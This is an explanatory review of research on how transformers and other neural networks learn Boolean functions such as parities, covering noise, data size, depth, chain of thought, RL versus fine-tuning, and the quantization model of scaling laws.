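The sensitivity of a Boolean function is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually, averaged over all inputs. A k-bit parity has sensitivity k, because flipping any of its k bits changes the output, while the majority of three bits has sensitivity 1.5. Earlier studies found that transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied how this tendency affects learning when the training inputs contain errors.

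They computed each label from a clean input, then flipped each input bit with probability p before showing it to the network, and tested the network on clean inputs. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time. For each experiment, they trained each architecture 300 times with different starting weights and training settings. On majorities of three or five bits among 20 to 50, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM at modest noise levels. Transformers also learnt a four-bit parity among 20 bits from noisy inputs more often than LSTMs did.

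This success was specific to those functions. When the input is noisy, parities and majorities of an odd number of bits are still their own best predictors, but most functions aren't. Take an AND of three bits and flip each bit with probability 0.25. If all three noisy bits are true, the chance that all three were true originally is 0.75³, or 42%, so the best answer is "false" on every input. A network that outputs probabilities would still rate this input as the most likely to be true, but its yes-or-no answer for it would be wrong on clean data.

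Peters and colleagues prove that such simplification is typical for random functions of many bits. Without noise, the best predictor has an average sensitivity of n/2. Their formula gives about 0.43n when 10% of the bits are flipped and about 0.30n when 25% are. In 3,200 experiments on random juntas of five to eight bits, transformers usually failed on clean inputs, although their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible. An ordinary validation set, with the same noise as the training data, would not have revealed the failure.

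To separate a bias towards simple functions from the effect of training for accuracy, Peters and colleagues chose a target that a much less sensitive function could roughly match in accuracy on noisy data. Transformers learned the less sensitive function, while LSTMs memorised the training data. When the loss also rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the target, but only for a narrow range of reward strengths. The noise levels in these experiments are high, and they say that natural data may contain less. The errors in their data were also independent from bit to bit, unlike most errors in text.

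### When more data slows a transformer down

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a small GPT-style transformer with an ordinary multilayer perceptron in more than 50,000 training runs. The task was a parity of half the input bits, so an 18-bit input had nine relevant bits. In some experiments, Paren flipped a fraction of the labels. This resembles Peters and colleagues' noise, because flipping an odd number of a parity's relevant input bits has the same effect as flipping the label.

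Transformers coped better with wrong labels, and perceptrons coped better with long parities. With 10,000 training steps and clean labels, the perceptron reliably learnt parities on inputs of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and up to 22 bits from ten times as many. The transformer also reached 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. These are its accuracies on 18-bit inputs:

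| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% |

(Both test results for 8,000 examples come from 10,000 steps, so the gap between them gives some idea of the variation between runs.)

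The transformer memorised its training set when given 2,400 examples. With 80,000, it couldn't fit the training data in 10,000 steps, but it learnt the parity perfectly in 100,000 steps. More data therefore slowed training without lowering the accuracy the network could eventually reach. On 22-bit inputs, the slowdown persisted even when the number of steps increased in proportion to the data. Training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000. Paren suggests that varied data weaken the signal in each gradient relative to the noise, but hasn't tested this. The result also fits the theory that a network can learn more from examples it sees repeatedly.

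Another experiment added shortcuts in the form of five short parities that each agreed with the label 60% of the time, while one longer parity always agreed. With fresh examples throughout, perceptrons got better at using the longer parity, but transformers often did worse than with 8,000 fixed examples. Transformers can therefore fail to find a complex rule even when it always predicts the label.

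The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptron, a lower learning rate and different regularisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Still, it is a reason for caution about the evidence in earlier sections, much of which comes from perceptrons. Data and training time may affect the learning of a parity differently in a transformer.

### What depth adds

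Depth can matter even more than the choice between perceptron and transformer. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions whose long Fourier terms are products of shorter ones. With eight inputs, an example is a weighted sum of three groups of terms:

- x1x2 + x3x4 + x5x6 + x7x8
- x1x2x3x4 + x5x6x7x8
- x1x2x3x4x5x6x7x8

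The first layer of a deep network can learn the four pairs, the second can multiply pairs to get the two four-bit products, and the third can multiply those. Each doubling of the input adds one layer, so 1,024 inputs need ten. Ren and colleagues prove that a network with about this many layers can learn such functions in polynomial time when it trains one layer at a time. They also prove that no network with a fixed number of layers, limited weights and a smooth activation function can even approximate the functions well as the input grows.

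This target has leap 2 at any input length, since the pairs introduce every bit. But the theory of the leap assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as the input grows, and here every bit is relevant, so the low leap doesn't mean that a shallow network can learn the function.

The theorem limits the weights severely. For a network with two hidden layers whose weight matrices can double the length of a vector, it applies only when there are at least about 2^4096 inputs. Without such a limit the claim would be false, because a two-layer network with about n neurons can compute the parity of all n bits if its weights may grow with n. The theorem also excludes ReLU. It shows that depth can make a difference in principle, which agrees with the composite parity experiments, where networks with two hidden layers learnt faster than those with one. It doesn't show which skills of a language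 model need depth.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can also gain depth by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, which researchers call chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses this for a one-layer transformer, splitting a k-bit parity into a tree of two-bit parities. For eight relevant bits, the transformer first writes the parities of four pairs of bits, then combines those in pairs to get two parities, then combines these two to get the answer.

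Each step requires attending to the right two earlier positions. If attention is split equally between them, the layer receives the average of their values, which is +1 or -1 when the values agree and 0 when they differ. A fixed function then turns +1 and -1 into +1, and 0 into -1, which gives the product, so training only has to find the two positions.

Kim and Suzuki prove that gradient methods can't find the parity in polynomial time if the loss covers only the final answer and k is proportional to the input length. The proof lets an adversary add exponentially small errors to the gradients. One gradient update is enough if the loss covers every intermediate product and training supplies the correct earlier products at each step (teacher forcing). Without teacher forcing, the transformer can still learn the parity in a number of updates that grows logarithmically, if it uses additional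 data to check its intermediate steps.

Most of the improvement comes from the intermediate labels, because each one reveals which two positions matter. Under the conjectured leap formula, learning an eight-bit parity among 100 inputs takes about 10^14 steps, but learning a two-bit parity takes only about 100. Worked solutions in text supply such labels, so a skill can be nearly unlearnable from questions and answers alone but easy to learn from explanations.

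*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for what it generates, and to ANDs and ORs as well as parities. It compares RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to match given text.

| Training | What each step is compared with | How the chain is learnt |
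|---|---|---|
| RL with a reward for every step | The correct result given the model's own previous step | All steps at once |
| SFT with teacher forcing | The correct result, given correct earlier steps | All steps at once |
| SFT without teacher forcing | The correct result, although the model's earlier steps may be wrong | One step at a time |
| RL with a reward for the final answer only | Only the final answer | Very hard for parities |

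In the third case, the labels for later steps are useful only once the earlier steps are right. RL can also become stepwise if its rewards use fixed labels in the same way. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the feedback on each step matters more than the choice between RL and SFT.

Their transformer has a built-in restriction that makes each step depend only on the one before it. They treat this as a stand-in for pretraining, but it already gives the network the way to divide up the problem. The result for final-answer rewards also averages over all possible parities, so a model that starts with no information about the target gets almost no signal. But if a pretrained model sometimes produces a correct chain, the reward can favour that chain.

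After a safety edit, a model that can no longer answer in one step might still reach the answer in several, so a developer should test it both ways. This is an inference from these results, since neither study edits a model.

### Does pretraining add skills one at a time?

Pretraining covers a vast number of skills, and its average loss falls smoothly, whereas the loss on a single parity drops suddenly. To reconcile the two, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete units, called quanta, which a model either has or hasn't learnt. They also suppose that it learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law.

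If the k-th quantum is useful on a share of examples proportional to k^(-(α+1)), the loss after learning n quanta is a constant plus a term proportional to n^(-α). If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, the loss above that constant falls as N^(-α), where N is the number of parameters. If each quantum needs a minimum number of examples, it falls as D^(-α/(α+1)), where D is the number of examples. For α = 0.4, the exponents are 0.4 and about 0.29.

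They tested this on 500 three-bit parities. Control bits selected one parity for each example, and the parities' frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each parity dropped abruptly, at different times for different parities, and the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a smooth curve, but they built the data to have the required structure.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about ten million tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. If each token depended on one quantum, its loss should drop at one particular model size. Some tokens behaved this way, but most improved at several sizes, and the losses didn't fall into two groups, learnt and not learnt. We can reconcile the quanta model with this result by assuming that most predictions use many quanta, but that makes the model harder to refute.

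Later work questions several parts of the model:

- **Training time.** *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results.
- **Sequence.** *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a theory in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.
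- **Independence.** *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model usually treats skills as independent, and that the quanta which researchers identify afterwards often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, give some support to the objection about independence. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study in which language models learnt component tasks before the tasks composed of them, as we would expect if the tasks formed a staircase. It also cites evidence that measuring the loss separately for different groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that don't show in the average. Other researchers assume the quantization model, so their derivations don't test whether quanta exist. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the model to argue that more expressive architectures scale better,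 and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training that repeats a limited dataset.

### Following features through pretraining

A direct test would track individual features across checkpoints. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks form internal features gradually before they suddenly master the task. This differs from grokking because the networks see each example only once and perform poorly on both training and test data until the jump. The result extends the finding of hidden progress in parity networks to transformers, though the tasks are still synthetic.

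For language models, the features have to come from a method such as a sparse autoencoder. If researchers fit a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint, they must work out which features correspond across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* warns that this matching is error-prone, because autoencoders with different random seeds learn partly different features even from the same model. A feature might then seem to appear or vanish when only the autoencoder has changed.

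A crosscoder fits one list of features to several checkpoints at once, so features don't have to be matched between checkpoints afterward. Each feature has its own vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present there. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two checkpoints by giving each feature a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means the feature belongs mostly to the first checkpoint, and a score near 1 means it belongs mostly to the second. The paper also measures how much each feature matters for the model's correct predictions, because a feature that helps reconstruct activations may not affect the output.

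In *Learning to Read Out*, multiplying all of a feature's lengths by the same number doesn't change the fit, so only their relative changes over training are meaningful. We also can't tell from a crosscoder whether its list contains the features the model uses.

The following table compares the assumptions with current language models.

| Assumption | Does it hold for large language models? | Prediction that depends on it |
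|---|---|---|
| Uniform inputs | No | Single bits give no hint of a parity, so finding k bits takes about n^(k-1) steps |
| Independent examples | Roughly, if documents are shuffled | Terms appear in the order given by the leap |
| Worst-case target | Unknown for most skills | No efficient gradient method finds the target |
| Fixed, small number of relevant inputs | Unknown, and doubtful for long texts | A low leap means fast learning |
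| Shallow perceptron | No | More data helps a network find a long parity; clauses have readable codes in one hidden layer |
| Feedback on the final answer only | No, since text often contains intermediate steps | Long parities stay out of reach |
| Random starting weights | Yes for pretraining, no for fine-tuning and edits | The network must find every relevant bit from scratch |
| Discrete skills, learnt in order of frequency | Disputed; most tokens improve at several model sizes | Each skill arrives suddenly, and rare skills come last |
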